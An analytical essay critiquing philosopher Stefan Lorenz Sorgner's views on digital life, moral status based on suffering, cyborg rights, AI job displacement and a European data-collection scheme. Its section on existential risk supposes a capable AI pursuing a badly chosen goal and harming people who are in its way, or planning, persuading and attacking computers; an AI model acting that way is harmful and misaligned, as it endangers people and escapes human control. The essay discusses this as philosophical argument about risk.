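Sorgner supports the forecast with a chronology. Life appeared about a billion years after the Earth formed. Humans and great apes last shared ancestors about six million years ago, writing dates from about 3400 BCE, and Apple unveiled the iPhone in 2007. He infers that even if digital life emerged soon, digital intentionality would still be a long way off. He seems to use "intentionality" to mean having purposes of one's own.

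The dates could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. By his figures, some 3.5 billion years passed between the first life and those common ancestors, about six million between the ancestors and writing, and only about 5,400 between writing and the iPhone. Neither conclusion is reliable, because engineers, unlike natural selection, can study and copy a working design. Sorgner is right that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is not a law of nature, but this only removes one argument for an early date. His best evidence is still that nobody has built a machine with a metabolism in the full sense.

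Sorgner also writes that a self-driving car would probably have something like digital intentionality if it decided to head for the North Sea to enjoy the fresh air. But a programmer could easily make a car drive to the coast, and we could not tell from its route whether it enjoyed anything.

### Suffering in place of dignity

A being has moral status if it is owed moral consideration for its own sake. Sorgner rejects the traditional concept of human dignity because it reserves this status for human beings. In *What does it Mean to Harm a Person* (2020), he complains that German law says animals are not things but still treats them as things. He thinks this preserves the belief in an immaterial soul, and that a liberal state should not impose that belief on the roughly one third of Germans who are sceptics, naturalists or atheists.

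Sorgner proposes degrees of personhood that depend on an entity's present capacity to suffer. An embryo without a brain or nervous system would therefore not be a person, while some animals would be. He takes the emphasis on suffering from the philosopher Peter Singer, but presents it as a widely shared judgement that may change. According to Fuller, Sorgner also concludes in the last part of the cyborg book that some animals may count as persons and some humans may not.

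In his reply to critics, Sorgner illustrates the priority of suffering with a hypothetical choice between saving two human beings and a chimpanzee, or one human being, a cockroach and a tree. He would save the first group, because the suffering of the cockroach and the tree is negligible by comparison. Someone who valued variety for its own sake would have to save the second.

The example counts against valuing variety but does not test human dignity. Removing one human from each side leaves a human and a chimpanzee on one side and a cockroach and a tree on the other, so a Kantian who cared only about humans would make the same choice as Sorgner. His 2020 essay contains a harder case, a choice between an elephant and a newborn with a severe mental disability. Singer's theory implies choosing the elephant. Sorgner calls the theory "quite conclusive" but is troubled that many enlightened people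 reject this answer. He wonders whether their reaction only reflects a human-centred culture, but leaves the question open.

Sorgner departs from Singer on machines. As he reads Singer, a person must have both sentience and self-consciousness, which would probably exclude an android such as Data in *Star Trek*. Sorgner suggests that this is too strict. A humiliated person suffers from realising that others do not value her, without any physical pain. People can also process things without noticing them. In a well-known experiment, many viewers counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. If there is such a thing as cognitive pain, and cognition can occur without consciousness, then an AI with sensors might one day have "non-conscious cognitive pain", and Data would then have moral status.

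If suffering is possible without consciousness, the argument about metabolism would no longer show that we owe a machine nothing, even if it showed that the machine is neither alive nor conscious.

But the evidence does not support the claim that suffering can occur without consciousness. Humiliation hurts because the humiliated person feels it. The gorilla experiment shows at most that people take in information without awareness, and a chess program can register that it is losing without suffering. Sorgner also mentions the hundred or so people who cannot feel physical pain, but they are conscious and can be miserable in other ways. His remaining example is the foetus, which may be able to feel pain from the sixth month although we would hardly call it conscious. He seems to mean wakefulness by "consciousness" here, but a foetus that feels pain is conscious in the sense that matters morally.

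Sorgner calls these reflections inconclusive and says that no known digital entity can recognise cognitive pain. His account would be better if it kept the claim that suffering matters whatever the sufferer is made of, but dropped the idea that suffering can go unfelt.

### A broken robot and a broken phone

A machine could matter morally for its own sake or because it belongs to a person, and Sorgner's account leaves room for both.

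Suppose a man smashes a care robot with a hammer. If the robot does not suffer, as present robots do not, he has wronged only its owner and perhaps the patient who relied on it. If he owns it and nobody needs it, he has wronged no one. Sorgner reasons this way about sex robots in the 2020 essay, arguing that simulated rape of a robot directly harms nobody because the robot neither suffers nor is conscious. If a later robot could suffer, the man would wrong the robot itself, and owning it would give him no more right to torment it than owning a dog would.

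Sorgner writes that our smartphones and avatars may belong to our personhood, but he does not mean that a phone can suffer. A woman with a failing memory might rely on her phone for names, appointments and the way home. If someone smashed it, she would be the victim. Her consent would make the act harmless, and a complete backup would make it much less serious, but neither would excuse hurting a robot that could suffer.

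If the phone is part of the woman, the attack looks more like an injury than damage to property. Boden's account of metabolism suggests one objection. An artificial hand may come to feel like part of its user's body, but it is not alive and does not hurt when someone pinches it. Sorgner can accept this, because he does not say that every part of a person must be alive. But he cannot use suffering alone to identify which objects are parts of a person, since the woman might grieve as much over a burnt box of letters. The phone differs from the letters because she thinks and acts through it, so he would need a criterion based on use as well as suffering.

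### Cyborg rights

Fuller argues that Sorgner does not take the cyborg rights movement seriously. His example is the artist Neil Harbisson, who has an antenna implanted in his skull that translates light waves into sound. The device began as a remedy for a congenital disability, but Harbisson now campaigns for cyborg rights as distinct from human rights. Fuller cites the philosopher Aleksandra Łukaszewicz, who has defended Harbisson's move out of humanity into a different category of personhood. Fuller thinks Sorgner never seriously considers what such a change would mean.

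Sorgner answers that cyborg rights have been central to his ethics. He says that *Philosophy of Posthuman Art* and his book on cyborgs both revise the concept of a person so that it may include smartphones and avatars. If a smartphone can be part of a person, the antenna fixed to Harbisson's skull surely can be too, and breaking it would injure him.

This answers the charge of neglect, which is only part of Fuller's complaint. Harbisson wants recognition as something other than human. On Sorgner's account, moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, which a new sense does not obviously increase, so the antenna gives Harbisson no separate standing. Leaving the species would not lower his status either. If we have all always been cyborgs, cyborg rights belong to everyone, including people with no implants. Sorgner has a good reason to protect the antenna, but he does not need the special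 category Harbisson is campaigning for.

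## AI as part of human life, and whether it could displace people

Sorgner expects technologies like Harbisson's antenna to become common. He told Mason that the decades around 2000 may have been a "Silicon Age", but that a "Cyborg Age" or even a "Biological Age" will follow. He means that people will use computers mainly to understand and improve living bodies. He would give cyborg technologies, brain-computer interfaces and gene technologies priority over uploading.

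### Devices in a living body

In 2018 a Taiwanese minister invited Sorgner to speak at a conference on smart cities, where he argued that we also need "upgraded humans" with bionic limbs, chips and sensors. His examples in John Cabot University's *Professor Stefan Lorenz Sorgner Featured on Fortune Italia* include a prosthetic hand that responds to electrical signals from muscles, and a microchip from Tufts University that fits on a front tooth. The prototype Tufts announced in 2018 detected only a few substances, such as salt, glucose and alcohol, so Sorgner overstates its abilities when he says it can analyse everything a person eats.

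Sorgner considers the transfer of data from the body to a computer the most important part of such technology. A reading from a tooth is not much use until a program compares it with other readings and with what researchers know about diet and disease. He hopes these comparisons will let people prevent illnesses before symptoms appear.

Sorgner told Mason about Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who sat at Columbia University in New York and moved a robot hand in his laboratory in England. Sensors in the robot's fingertips sent signals back, so Warwick could feel the table it touched. Sorgner calls this a brain-computer interface, although the electrodes were in a nerve in Warwick's left arm. Sorgner infers that the gap between the organic and the non-organic may be fairly small. He would like some of his own memory to be as good as his hard drive's, but he adds that storing some of a person's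 information outside the body is very different from putting life and self-consciousness on a hard drive.

Sorgner discusses a more everyday example, a cochlear implant regulated by a smartphone, in an August 2025 essay for the Italian magazine *L'Espresso*. The summary in John Cabot University's *Overcoming the Biological Limits of Humanity* (2025) calls the implant "a political artifact" as well as a medical device. An external microphone and processor turn sound into electrical signals, and electrodes in the inner ear pass the signals to the auditory nerve. With the phone, the wearer can turn up the volume or choose a setting for a noisy restaurant.

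Because the person still does the hearing, the implant can do part of the ear's work without being alive or conscious. This is why Sorgner can welcome such devices and still doubt that machines will soon have minds. The device is political because other people may have some control over it. A manufacturer could change the software, stop supporting the app or record how the wearer uses it. The essay therefore raises the questions of who owns the data that implants produce and who sets the standards.

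### The singularity and the zoo

Sorgner thinks the singularity is far off, so he told Paić that we need not fear AIs "putting us into a zoo". A summary of Sorgner (2025), *Religion, Politics, and Original, Classic, and Euro-Transhumanism*, lists twelve differences between his own transhumanism and the classic kind, including his scepticism that superintelligence will arrive soon.

He goes further in the 2026 chapter, where he calls it "highly implausible" to regard AI systems as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. When he introduces the subject, he refers readers to his other 2026 work, the book *Euro-Transhumanism: Twisting truth, goodness, beauty*. The chapter's own argument runs roughly as follows:

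1. AI is an existential risk only if strong AI, which has all human capabilities, or a superintelligence that far exceeds them will emerge in the near future.
2. Human capabilities include consciousness, self-awareness, emotion and intentionality, as well as musical and athletic intelligence.
3. No digital entity is even alive, so machines are a long way from having all of these.
4. So AI is not an existential risk in the near future.

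Sorgner denies only that we should expect a superintelligence to soon see humans as enemies and try to destroy them or put them in a zoo.

The second step sets a very high standard for strong AI, and this weakens the first. If a machine must be musical and athletic to count as strong AI, a machine could fall short of that standard and still be extremely dangerous, for example by breaking into a power grid. To get from "not alive or conscious" to "not a threat", Sorgner needs a further premise, that only conscious systems can seriously harm or displace people.

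That premise is false, as one of Sorgner's own examples shows. He often praises the vaccine that eradicated smallpox. Ordinary viruses have no metabolism and nobody thinks they are conscious, yet smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century.

People defeated smallpox partly because they could plan and the virus couldn't. But planning doesn't obviously require feeling. A chess program can find a sequence of moves that traps its opponent's king without wanting to win. A program that could plan as well in the wider world would be more dangerous than a virus, whether or not it felt anything.

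Sorgner might answer that an unconscious machine could not regard us as enemies. That is probably true if regarding someone as an enemy involves resentment or fear. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Sorgner cites, Bostrom worries about a very capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal and harms people because they are in the way, not out of hostility. His definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a system would have any experiences.

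The *L'Espresso* essay is also more cautious than the chapter. According to John Cabot University, Sorgner concludes in it that there are real risks of extinction, including from "technological accidents". He may have meant something other than AI, such as an engineered germ. But AI could cause an accident without being hostile, so he would still have to explain why an AI failure could not be one of these accidents.

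He could defend his conclusion better by arguing that no AI system will soon be able to overpower us. That forecast could well be right. The relevant capabilities would be planning, persuading people, and attacking computers or making weapons, and researchers can measure progress in these without first deciding what consciousness is.

Sorgner also suspects that classic transhumanists talk about existential risk to divert attention from questions about data. He offers no evidence of this motive, and a warning can be correct even if it suits the person giving it. The two subjects are also hard to separate, because he says the success of AI systems depends crucially on the volume of data. A policy of collecting much more data would therefore probably help to build more capable systems.

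### Machines that take over work

AI could displace people from their jobs long before it threatened their survival, but Sorgner does not discuss machines taking over people's work in the 2026 chapter or with Mason and Paić. He says much more about machines joining with people. He comes closest to the subject when he tells Mason about two forecasts from Silicon Valley, that people will end up on hard drives and that algorithms will become more capable than humans through their own digital evolution. He finds both implausible. One can read this as a preference for integration over replacement, but he doesn't put it in those terms.

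The best evidence on whether AI could replace people comes from tests of whole pieces of work. For *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured the share in which an agent's result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, working at high effort, scored 41.3 per cent, against about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

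The 41 per cent figure does not apply to all jobs, because the index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, which leaves out nursing and plumbing. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and take responsibility for mistakes. Even the best model failed on more than half the projects, and a client needs someone who can recognise the failures.

But the index does show that machines can take over paid work without being alive. None of these agents has a metabolism in the full sense, and a client who receives a good design has no reason to ask whether the designer enjoyed making it. Fuller thinks that Sorgner's dismissive attitude to AI is likely to put him on "the wrong side of history". The results give Fuller some support on what AI can do, but not on whether silicon-based persons are coming.

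Technology can also help and replace the same person. A court stenographer who is losing her hearing might get a cochlear implant that lets her follow the proceedings again and keep working. If the court buys a transcription program a year later, she still benefits from the implant but loses her job, because the court was paying for a transcript and can now get one without her.

The same thing can happen when the technology that helps people is AI. Suppose ten illustrators each produce ten drawings a month, and their clients want 100 in total. If AI doubles each illustrator's output, five of them can supply all 100. Those five have become more capable, but the other five have lost their work. If cheaper drawings lead clients to order 200, all ten keep their jobs. But if clients can get good drawings directly from an AI agent, even a large rise in demand may not help the illustrators. So Sorgner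 may be right that people will become more capable by joining with technology, but employers may not need them even then.

### A data social contract

Sorgner's main warnings are about personal data. In his reply to critics, he says he is very reluctant to share his own data at present, mainly because the owners of big technology companies get the benefits. He also fears that voters could elect authoritarian politicians who would use a public store of data for their own ends. He told Q Magazine's *70 Years of Transumanism* (2021) that digital technology makes it possible to create totalitarian structures "on an unprecedented scale".

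He nevertheless wants Europe to collect far more data. In the 2026 chapter, he argues that AI and biotechnology need large amounts of data, that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes it hard to obtain, and that Europe will therefore fall further behind the United States and China. He proposes that a European political institution collect comprehensive data about identifiable people. Algorithms would do nearly all the monitoring, and humans would see the data only in exceptional cases. The profits would support and extend universal public health insurance. He says one could call this a European social credit system, but he prefers the name "data social contract".

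Sorgner considers the objection that a state which takes everyone's data is expropriating them. He replies, in a passage from the cyborg book quoted in Umbrello's *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion*, that the data would be payment for a service. Most people want a longer healthy life, health insurance serves that interest, and the data would cover at least part of the cost. This makes the scheme look like a tax, which can also be legitimate without each person's consent. But a government cannot easily give back what it has learned about someone's illnesses, as it could refund a tax.

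The money would probably cover only a small part of the cost. Health care in the EU costs roughly €1.7 trillion a year. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising based on personal data, had worldwide revenue of about $165 billion in 2024. Even if Europe collected all of that revenue and had no expenses, it could pay for less than a tenth of its health care. Better prevention and research might be worth more than the direct profits, though Sorgner would need estimates to show it. If AI reduces paid employment, funding health insurance from a source other than wages would become more attractive.

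The restriction on human access to the data is meant to protect negative freedom, the absence of constraint. Sorgner told Q Magazine that we could promote health and freedom this way but "would have to let go of privacy". His rule would stop a curious official from reading a neighbour's medical file, but it would do much less against a government that misused the algorithms. One program might search everybody's data for signs of heart disease, and another might search it for people who attended a demonstration and automatically cancel their travel permits, both without any human needing to look at the data.

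Fuller finds the plan utopian because it would require such sophisticated administration. Sorgner replies that China already collects personalised data at the political level, and that cultures can change quickly, as Germany did when it became a liberal democracy after 1945. The Chinese example is weaker than he thinks, because what people call the social credit system is largely a collection of separate blacklists and regulatory records, many of them about companies. The German example also works against him, because in 1933 the country went from a damaged democracy to a dictatorship within months, and a new government of that kind would inherit whatever data the old one had collected.

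### Umbrello's objection

Umbrello thinks the plan reflects an "instrumentalist" view, that technologies are neutral tools people can use well or badly. He thinks technology and society shape each other, so a system's design makes some uses easier and others harder.

His opening example is a heatwave in Colorado in 2022, when the energy company Xcel prevented many customers with smart thermostats from adjusting the temperature in their homes. These customers had joined a rewards programme, and the company cited an energy emergency. It could not have done this to people with old-fashioned thermostats. A cochlear implant connected to a phone raises a similar worry, because a connection that gives the wearer more control may also give others some control.

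Umbrello adds that such systems are hard to remove. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that we cannot know all the effects of a technology until people use it widely, but by then it may be too late to get rid of it. He also compares Sorgner's reasoning with that of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. One of its internal documents called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI, and the commission worried that American institutions were slowing the country down in its competition with China. In Umbrello's view, Sorgner and the commission both argue that the West must do something because China does it, although he grants that Sorgner wants to do it democratically.

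Sorgner replies that technologies are means, but they "also alter who we are". He agrees that a store of personalised data makes authoritarian abuse more likely, but says abuse is not inevitable. On copying China, he argues that if another country has a smallpox vaccine that works, we should use it too.

The label "instrumentalist" doesn't fit Sorgner well. He thinks that learning a language turned us into cyborgs, so he cannot believe that technologies leave their users unchanged, and Umbrello admits in a footnote that the book contains more than an instrumental view. But the vaccine is a poor comparison for a data store, because the store's value to citizens depends on who controls it, while a vaccinated person stays protected whoever wins the next election.

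Sorgner also accepts most of what Umbrello's argument requires. Umbrello can grant that democratic use is possible and still argue that abuse is likely enough, and hard enough to reverse, to justify extreme caution. Sorgner agrees that caution is needed, and says the possibilities leave him "terribly scared". He still favours going ahead because he sees no other practical way for Europe to maintain its quality of life and social security.

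Sorgner prefers to collect all digital traces because he thinks this is more efficient, but a complete record is also the most useful one for an authoritarian government. He does not compare his plan with less sweeping ones. A public institution could collect only health data, delete it after a fixed period, or leave it on people's own devices and gather only the results of calculations. For example, a clinic adjusting a cochlear implant may need to know how many hours a day the patient wears it and which settings she uses, but it does not need to know where she went or whom she was listening to.
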